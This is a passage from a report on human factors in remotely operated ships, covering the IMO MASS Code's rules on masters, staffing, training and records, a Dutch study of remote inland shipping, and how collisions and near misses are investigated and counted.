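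Both sides may be right, because whether an explanation helps depends on when it appears. Reading 60 words at 240 words a minute takes 15 seconds. A ferry operator with 20 seconds to act would have five left. A cargo ship operator who needs two minutes to understand a situation would gain time if reading the explanation cut that by more than 15 seconds. Mercado and colleagues' participants were planning missions, so their results are weak evidence about an operator with 20 seconds to act.

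Zhang and colleagues propose software that adjusts how much it explains, and when, according to the risk and the operator's state. In an emergency, it might show only the action needed and give the reasons later. The proposal is still a framework, and it depends on the software correctly estimating how busy the operator is, which the Tetris experiment suggests is difficult. A simpler design would always show the automation's plan and main source of uncertainty in a few words, and let the operator open the reasons when there is time.

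## Organisational causes in the rules and in real incidents

An operator who no longer trusts an alarm can complain about it, but usually only a manager can get it changed. Managers also decide how many people work each shift, who may take control without asking, what operators practise and how long a ship stays at sea, and any of these decisions can become a latent condition.

Suppose a ferry company gives each operator three ferries instead of two to save money. Its procedures require operators to call a captain before taking control, and one captain covers the whole centre. Operators have practised with one ferry in trouble but never with two. One evening, two ferries need help while the captain is already on the phone. The log will record a late takeover by the operator, but the causes include commercial pressure, thin staffing, a rule limiting the operator's authority and a gap in training.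 In HFACS, all four would be classified above the level of the unsafe act.

Regulators can forbid some of these conditions before they cause harm. The main international attempt is the MASS Code, a voluntary code that IMO adopted in May 2026 and that governments could apply from 1 July. It covers cargo ships that come under SOLAS, the main convention on ship safety, but not warships or high-speed cargo craft. IMO also invites governments to apply it "as far as practicable" to ships of less than 500 gross tonnage. Many of the uncrewed vessels working in 2026 are small survey craft, so only this invitation applies to them. The Code does not cover passenger ferries like the one in the NTNU experiment.

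### A master who may be ashore

Under the Code, every MASS has a human master, however much of the work is automated. The master may be in an ROC, but needs the means to intervene and is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment. Before taking command, a new master should have enough time to build situation awareness and get to know the ship and the ROC. The automation should not be able to use or change a voyage plan until the master has approved it.

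UiT's *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, a legal analysis, argues that the master's office remains but its location changes. It separates the master's operational responsibility from the accountability of those who design or run the software, and both of these from legal liability. The Code deals mainly with the master's operational responsibility and leaves liability open. If software chooses a bad course while the data link is down, the master ashore is still responsible for the ship under the Code, but a court would have to look outside the Code to decide who pays for the damage.

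The Code allows each ship only one master at a time but does not limit a master to one ship. The MUNIN project planned for one captain to cover 30 ships. Under IMO's provisions on alerts, the master should receive alerts and have access to the alert system at all times. The alarm described earlier sounds about five times per ship in an eight-hour shift, so a master of 30 ships would get one roughly every three minutes. A flag state could refuse to approve such an arrangement, but would have to rely on general principles about safe staffing.

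Emergencies are harder still. Once an emergency alarm sounds, "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control until the emergency is over. A master with emergencies on two ships can't be dedicated to both. The company could give someone else command of one ship, but the new master would need time to understand the situation. IMO's safety committee agreed that separate provisions on delegating the master's duties were unnecessary "at this stage", so each company and flag state will have to decide how to handle this.

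IMO expects the master to be on board if crew or anyone else is. This makes sense for a planned voyage with a maintenance team, but IMO also expects uncrewed ships to be able to rescue people from the sea and to give those rescued a way to talk to the ROC. Taken literally, the provision on masters would require an uncrewed ship to have a master on board once it had rescued someone. IMO presumably didn't intend this, and the binding version could easily make an exception.

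### Staffing without a number

The Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. Flag states instead issue a minimum safe manning document for the ROC's work on each ship, and an ROC with several ships also needs a joint plan for its watches. The joint plan shows whether the same person has been counted for more than one ship. If six ships' documents each required one qualified navigator on watch, a company with a single navigator would appear to comply with all six without the joint plan.

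IMO wants staffing to take account of fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation. A company seeking approval should also describe how tasks are divided between people and machines, in enough detail for someone to evaluate the operators' expected workload. The Code gives no method for this evaluation and no threshold for excessive workload. A fixed threshold would have been hard to justify because sensor and questionnaire measurements of workload agree poorly, but without one a company and an official can reach opposite conclusions about the same plan.

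One provision applies directly to the company in the ferry example. If a flag state has approved an ROC's operators to control one ship and the company adds a second, "it may be necessary to review the approval assumptions". Such a review could reveal a latent condition as managers create it, but the word "may" leaves much to the official's discretion. The review also concerns planned changes, so it would not cover an evening when one operator is ill and the remaining operator takes on the extra ships. To detect that, an inspector would need the staffing records that IMO expects companies to keep.

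The UK position is stricter, allowing a remote operator to control only one vessel at a time. An inspector can check this by counting vessels, which is easier than judging workload. How much the rule restricts companies depends on what counts as control. If control includes monitoring, the rule prevents one person from supervising a fleet. If it means only direct control, an operator could steer one vessel while nominally watching five others, which would get very little attention.

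Yoo and Kim's staffing estimate implies that a company would need about six operators for each vessel under the strict reading, so it has a strong financial reason to argue against such a limit. There are also safety arguments against it, because an operator supervising one ship may have almost nothing to do in mid-ocean but more than enough work in a crowded port.

Still, one vessel is a sensible starting point while the evidence for larger numbers is so weak. A company that wants more could be asked to show that its operators can cope on its own route and with its own displays.

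Where one desk handles several ships, IMO wants alerts sorted by ship and a way to pass selected ships' alerts to another desk. It also wants an abnormal situation that affects more than one ship to always count as an alarm. This is the most useful provision for problems like a shared satellite failure. Passing alerts to another desk helps only if someone is at that desk, which again depends on staffing.

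### Training without a syllabus

Under the Code, remote operators should be qualified to at least the level the STCW Convention sets for the equivalent job on a ship. They should also have training in remote operation, get to know each ship assigned to them, and take part in drills. A company that follows the Code therefore couldn't fill a navigator's post with a video gamer with no nautical training, even though gamers and navigators did equally well in the NTNU ferry task.

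IMO also wants remote operators to help test a system in realistic conditions before it is certified. These tests could be a cheap way to find latent design faults. An operator who tries out the canal ferry with two boats approaching may discover that the message "stopped for traffic" is misleading, and the engineers can then change it before passengers depend on it.

The content of the extra training is unsettled. IMO's safety committee agreed to start with general provisions in the voluntary Code, then develop guidance while countries gain experience, and finally set mandatory standards. Until the guidance exists, one flag state could accept a two-day course while another requires months in a simulator. The committee also postponed a Saudi proposal to include human-automation interaction in the Code, and the Cook Islands' delegation complained that the draft gave too little attention to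 the human element.

A flag state may accept time in an ROC as equivalent to sea service when an officer renews a certificate. That is fair to people who now do the work ashore, but an officer whose ships nearly always steer themselves could keep renewing a certificate without steering one by hand. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice would then apply to a fully certified officer. A company can counter this with regular simulator sessions that include failed links and bad handovers, if it is willing to release operators from their desks to attend.

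### Control rooms, companies and records

Two people who both believe they are steering a ship can be as dangerous as nobody steering it. IMO's provisions for control rooms allow only one location to have control at a time, and displays in the ROC and on the ship should both show which location has it. A transfer must not leave a period when nobody has control. The means of overriding the automation should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides, but an operator who uses it may still need time to understand the situation.

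Authority can also become unclear between companies. A shipping company may have a separate firm run the ROC under its own safety management system, provided that the flag state agrees and the two companies' systems fit together. Suppose the ROC firm knows that its operators are exhausted on Friday nights, while the shipping company sets the timetable that makes Fridays so busy. Each firm then has only part of the information needed to fix the problem. IMO asks the shipping company to document how it divides tasks with the ROC, but the documented tasks may not include passing complaints to the other firm.

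The Code's chapter on safety management lists "emotional pressure" and stress among the matters a company should consider, but not commercial pressure. A manager who keeps a tired operator on duty to avoid a late arrival could therefore have a complete set of procedures but no rule about when safety justifies the cost of a delay.

How much of this an investigator can find out later depends on the records. IMO wants companies to store enough data to reconstruct the ship's operation, including decisions by operators and software, for at least 30 days. That is long enough to reconstruct a late turn, but it may be too short to show that an alarm had been giving false warnings for months, or that responses slowed after managers cut the night shift. Keeping alarm logs and rosters for a year would cost little and make latent conditions much easier to trace.

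### The timetable for a binding code

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out the steps towards mandatory rules:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | The voluntary Code takes effect |
| December 2026 | The safety committee is due to resume work on a framework for gathering experience |
| 2028 | Work on the mandatory code |
| By 1 July 2030 | Expected adoption |
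| 1 January 2032 | Entry into force |

The schedule is tight. At the May meeting, the working group ran out of time to discuss the framework for gathering experience. According to IMO's report of the meeting, several delegations considered the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The committee kept its target date but accepted that the date might have to change. IMO's road map includes four summaries of the data, a comprehensive report, and a check on whether the code is mature enough to keep to the date. If countries begin collecting data in 2027, drafting will start in 2028 with about a year of data.

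Engineers also have to turn broad goals into tests. Liam Talbot, who co-chairs a group on autonomous ships at IMarEST, a professional institute for marine engineers, supports the goal-based approach in the institute's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* because the ships and technologies vary so much. But he asks how a ship would detect that it is approaching the limits of safe operation, and what evidence would show that its fallback behaviour is safe. He warns that the sector could become fragmented if every company, supplier and regulator answers these questions separately. Human factors requirements could vary in the same way, with "ample time" for an operator to take over meaning one minute in one approval and five in another.

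### The Dutch study of inland shipping

These questions were more pressing for Dutch officials because a company was already steering inland vessels from shore experimentally. At the end of 2024, the waterways authority Rijkswaterstaat commissioned MARIN to examine the risks. In *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, Schipper and Hijdra (2025) started from MARIN's existing analysis of the goals and tasks of running a ship, and reassigned the wheelhouse tasks to an operator ashore. They assumed that nobody would be in the wheelhouse, which goes further than current practice but let them identify every task the operator would have to take over.

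The researchers observed remote operation in the port of Rotterdam twice. They watched from on board a vessel as control passed to the ROC and back, including an emergency return to the wheelhouse. They also watched operators manoeuvre and moor from the ROC. They had data on the vessel's controls and movements from around the time of eight changes of control on four days, and experts checked parts of the analysis at a meeting.

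MARIN defines risk as a sequence of events that may end with somebody failing at a task and so missing a goal. Its researchers prefer this to the usual combination of an accident's probability and consequences, because people adapt so much that accidents are hard to predict. The definition suits a search for weak points, but the results are not accident probabilities, so they can't show whether a remotely steered barge is safer than an ordinary one.

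The study identified 11 risks:

| Part of the work | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Preparing and transferring control | Voyage planning; briefing of the operators; changeover between wheelhouse and ROC |
| Watching the surroundings | Depth under the keel; traffic; obstacles; the vessel's own position; weather; other conditions, such as the limits of the waterway |
| Watching the vessel | Steering and propulsion; fire detection |

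Most of the first group is organisational. Schipper and Hijdra recommend formal procedures for briefings and changeovers. They also recommend that the boatmaster, the inland equivalent of a ship's master, check the ROC's voyage plan. A boatmaster who hands over without mentioning a faulty depth sounder creates a hidden hazard for the operator ashore. A standard list of questions would make that omission less likely.

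Total loss of the data connection remained the critical concern. Schipper and Hijdra conclude that a competent person has to stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel can hold a safe position or track by itself. For example, if the link fails on a barge travelling at 12 km/h and the boatmaster is two minutes away, the barge covers 400 metres before anyone touches the controls. That may be longer than the straight stretch of river ahead. Whether crews can be smaller therefore depends on what the vessel can do by itself when the connection fails. They also note that crew members other than the boatmaster may lack the training to help.

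The study is of limited use for examining organisational causes because it assumes that both the boatmaster and the operator are properly certified, free of fatigue and illness, and not busy with conflicting tasks. It therefore excludes tired operators and those with three barges. This is a reasonable way to isolate the risks of remote control itself, but a company that dealt with all 11 risks would still have to examine its rosters and the number of vessels per desk. The evidence also comes largely from one supplier's operation, although the researchers tried to draw general conclusions and did not evaluate that supplier.

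The researchers also assume that a boatmaster on board remains responsible even when away from the wheelhouse, and can take back control at any time. This gives the crew a clear authority in an emergency, but the rest of the time it makes the boatmaster responsible for someone else's steering, which they may not be watching.

### A collision in a wind farm

Real incidents could show which of these weaknesses cause harm, but only if investigators can establish what happened. On 19 September 2025 the Iceni Legend, which carries technicians to offshore wind turbines, collided with the uncrewed survey vessel X-18 in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, 48 km from Lowestoft in England. Riviera's *UK government starts investigating CTV autonomous vessel collision* (2025) reported that the UK's MAIB had opened an investigation.

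Those are the established facts, and they include no cause. The opening of an investigation does not mean that the uncrewed vessel was at fault. MAIB's *Current investigations* explains that a full investigation leads to a published report, after interested parties have had a chance to comment on a draft. A reader who wants to learn from the case needs that report, because the same collision could have several explanations:

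| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| X-18's sensors missed the other vessel | Recorded sensor data without a track for the Iceni Legend |
| The automation raised an alarm and the operator responded late | An alarm log and the time of the operator's first command |
| The operator was busy with another vessel | The roster and the records from that operator's screens |
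| The link delayed or lost a command | A command in the ROC's log that is late or missing in the vessel's |
| The Iceni Legend's crew did not keep a proper lookout | Interviews, radar recordings and the vessel's track |

All five are hypotheses, and more than one could be true. The last deserves as much attention as the others, since MAIB has criticised lookouts on crewed ships after several collisions. If the operator had been busy with another vessel, an analyst would have to ask who had assigned it and whether anyone had checked the workload.

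### Who was in command, and who was steering?

A barge collision near Rotterdam shows how an incident can be misclassified. A captain was on board and in command, so it would be a mistake to count the collision as one caused by an uncrewed ship, or to blame an operator ashore merely because remote control is in use in the area. A database with a single category for "autonomous or remote" could easily hide these differences.

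Knowing that the captain was in command doesn't show who was steering either, because under the principle that Schipper and Hijdra adopt, a boatmaster on board stays in command even while an operator ashore has the controls. An investigator therefore has to determine separately who was on board, who was in command, and which location had control in the minutes before the collision. A log of every change of control would settle the last question. If the ROC was steering, the collision was a remote-operation accident even with the captain on board. If the captain was steering, it would provide little evidence about remote operation, except perhaps about how the captain had received the controls.

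### Pressure to stay out longer

Commercial pressure is harder to find in a log than a change of control. In one case, a survey vessel capsized after its mission was extended under commercial pressure. An investigator can check the extension and the capsize against the mission plan and the vessel's track. The pressure is a reported cause and needs separate evidence, such as a contract with penalties for delay or a message urging the team to finish the job.

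It is a further inference that the extension caused the capsize. This inference would be strong if the vessel was safe at its planned return time and the sea grew rougher afterwards, but weak if a hatch had been leaking since the morning, because the vessel might then have capsized even if it had headed home on time. The remedy depends on the cause, because a rule that only a person without responsibility for the budget may extend a mission would help against pressure but not against a leaking hatch.

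A decision to stay out may also feel less serious with nobody aboard, because a manager who keeps an uncrewed vessel at sea in worsening weather is mainly risking equipment and other people's safety rather than the lives of a crew. That could make extensions more common, although nobody has measured whether it does.

### The perceptual cycle and an aircraft accident

Lynch analysed an accident involving an unmanned aircraft, because unmanned aircraft have a longer history than unmanned ships. The analysis used the *perceptual cycle model*, which goes back to the psychologist Ulric Neisser. In this model, people have a *schema*, a set of expectations from training and experience, that directs what they do and where they look. What they find confirms or changes the schema, and the cycle starts again.

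The canal ferry shows how the cycle can go wrong. The operator expects the automation to deal with traffic (schema), sees the ferry stop, and turns to another ferry's screen (action). The first ferry's display reads "stopped for traffic" (world), which fits the expectation. The operator is no longer looking at the canal, so they don't see the second boat and their expectation goes uncorrected. At each point the operator has behaved reasonably given what they knew. The model helps an investigator avoid judging the operator with hindsight and find organisational causes at every stage: training shaped the expectation, the division of work drew the operator's attention away, and a designer chose the message.

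Lynch drew one cycle for what happened in the aircraft accident and another for what should have happened. The differences between them pointed to the operators' situation awareness, unclear roles, training and interface design. IMO's provisions on authority, training and control rooms deal with the same matters, which is a modest reason to think that the provisions address real problems.

The evidence for the two cycles differs. An investigator can establish what the crew did and what their displays showed, but has to infer what they expected unless they described it, and any description relies on their memory after an accident. Somebody who knew the outcome reconstructed the cycle for what should have happened. The comparison also rests on one accident, and it involved an aircraft, which can't stop and wait while its operator thinks. The comparison is a reason to ask about roles and training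 in an ROC, but it can't be used to estimate how often they cause accidents at sea.

### Why voluntary reports cannot give accident rates

A near miss in a busy port usually leaves no damage, so it may enter the record only if somebody chooses to report it. Reports of this kind are valuable because a single one can reveal a problem that no designer thought of. They can't show how common the problem is. Suppose two companies each operate uncrewed vessels for 10,000 hours:

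| Company | Near misses that happened | Near misses reported | Apparent rate per 1,000 hours | True rate per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 20 | 2 | 2.5 |
| B | 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 |

Counting near-miss reports could reward the company with the worse latent conditions. For example, company A might file 20 reports and company B only 5, although B has four times as many near misses. A would then appear four times as dangerous because its staff report most of what happens, perhaps because their managers thank them for it. If B's managers stopped punishing people for mistakes, its reports might rise from 5 to 50 while its vessels became safer.

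Even complete reports would not be enough without a measure of how much work the companies did. An operator who supervises six ships for eight hours works 8 operator-hours, but the ships sail for 48 ship-hours. One near miss in that shift is one per 8 operator-hours or one per 48 ship-hours, and a company that wants to look safe will prefer the rate per ship-hour. For changes of control, the number of failures per changeover is more useful than either rate.

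IMO could avoid these problems when it designs its experience-gathering period. Some delegations asked for standardised reports, and others warned against making them too burdensome. A short form would be enough if it covered months with and without incidents and recorded hours in each mode of operation, ships per operator and changes of control. Companies would also need a common definition of a near miss, such as passing within a set distance of another ship. Because the Code is voluntary, the countries and companies that take part may be more careful than the rest, so even good data from them would not represent the whole industry.
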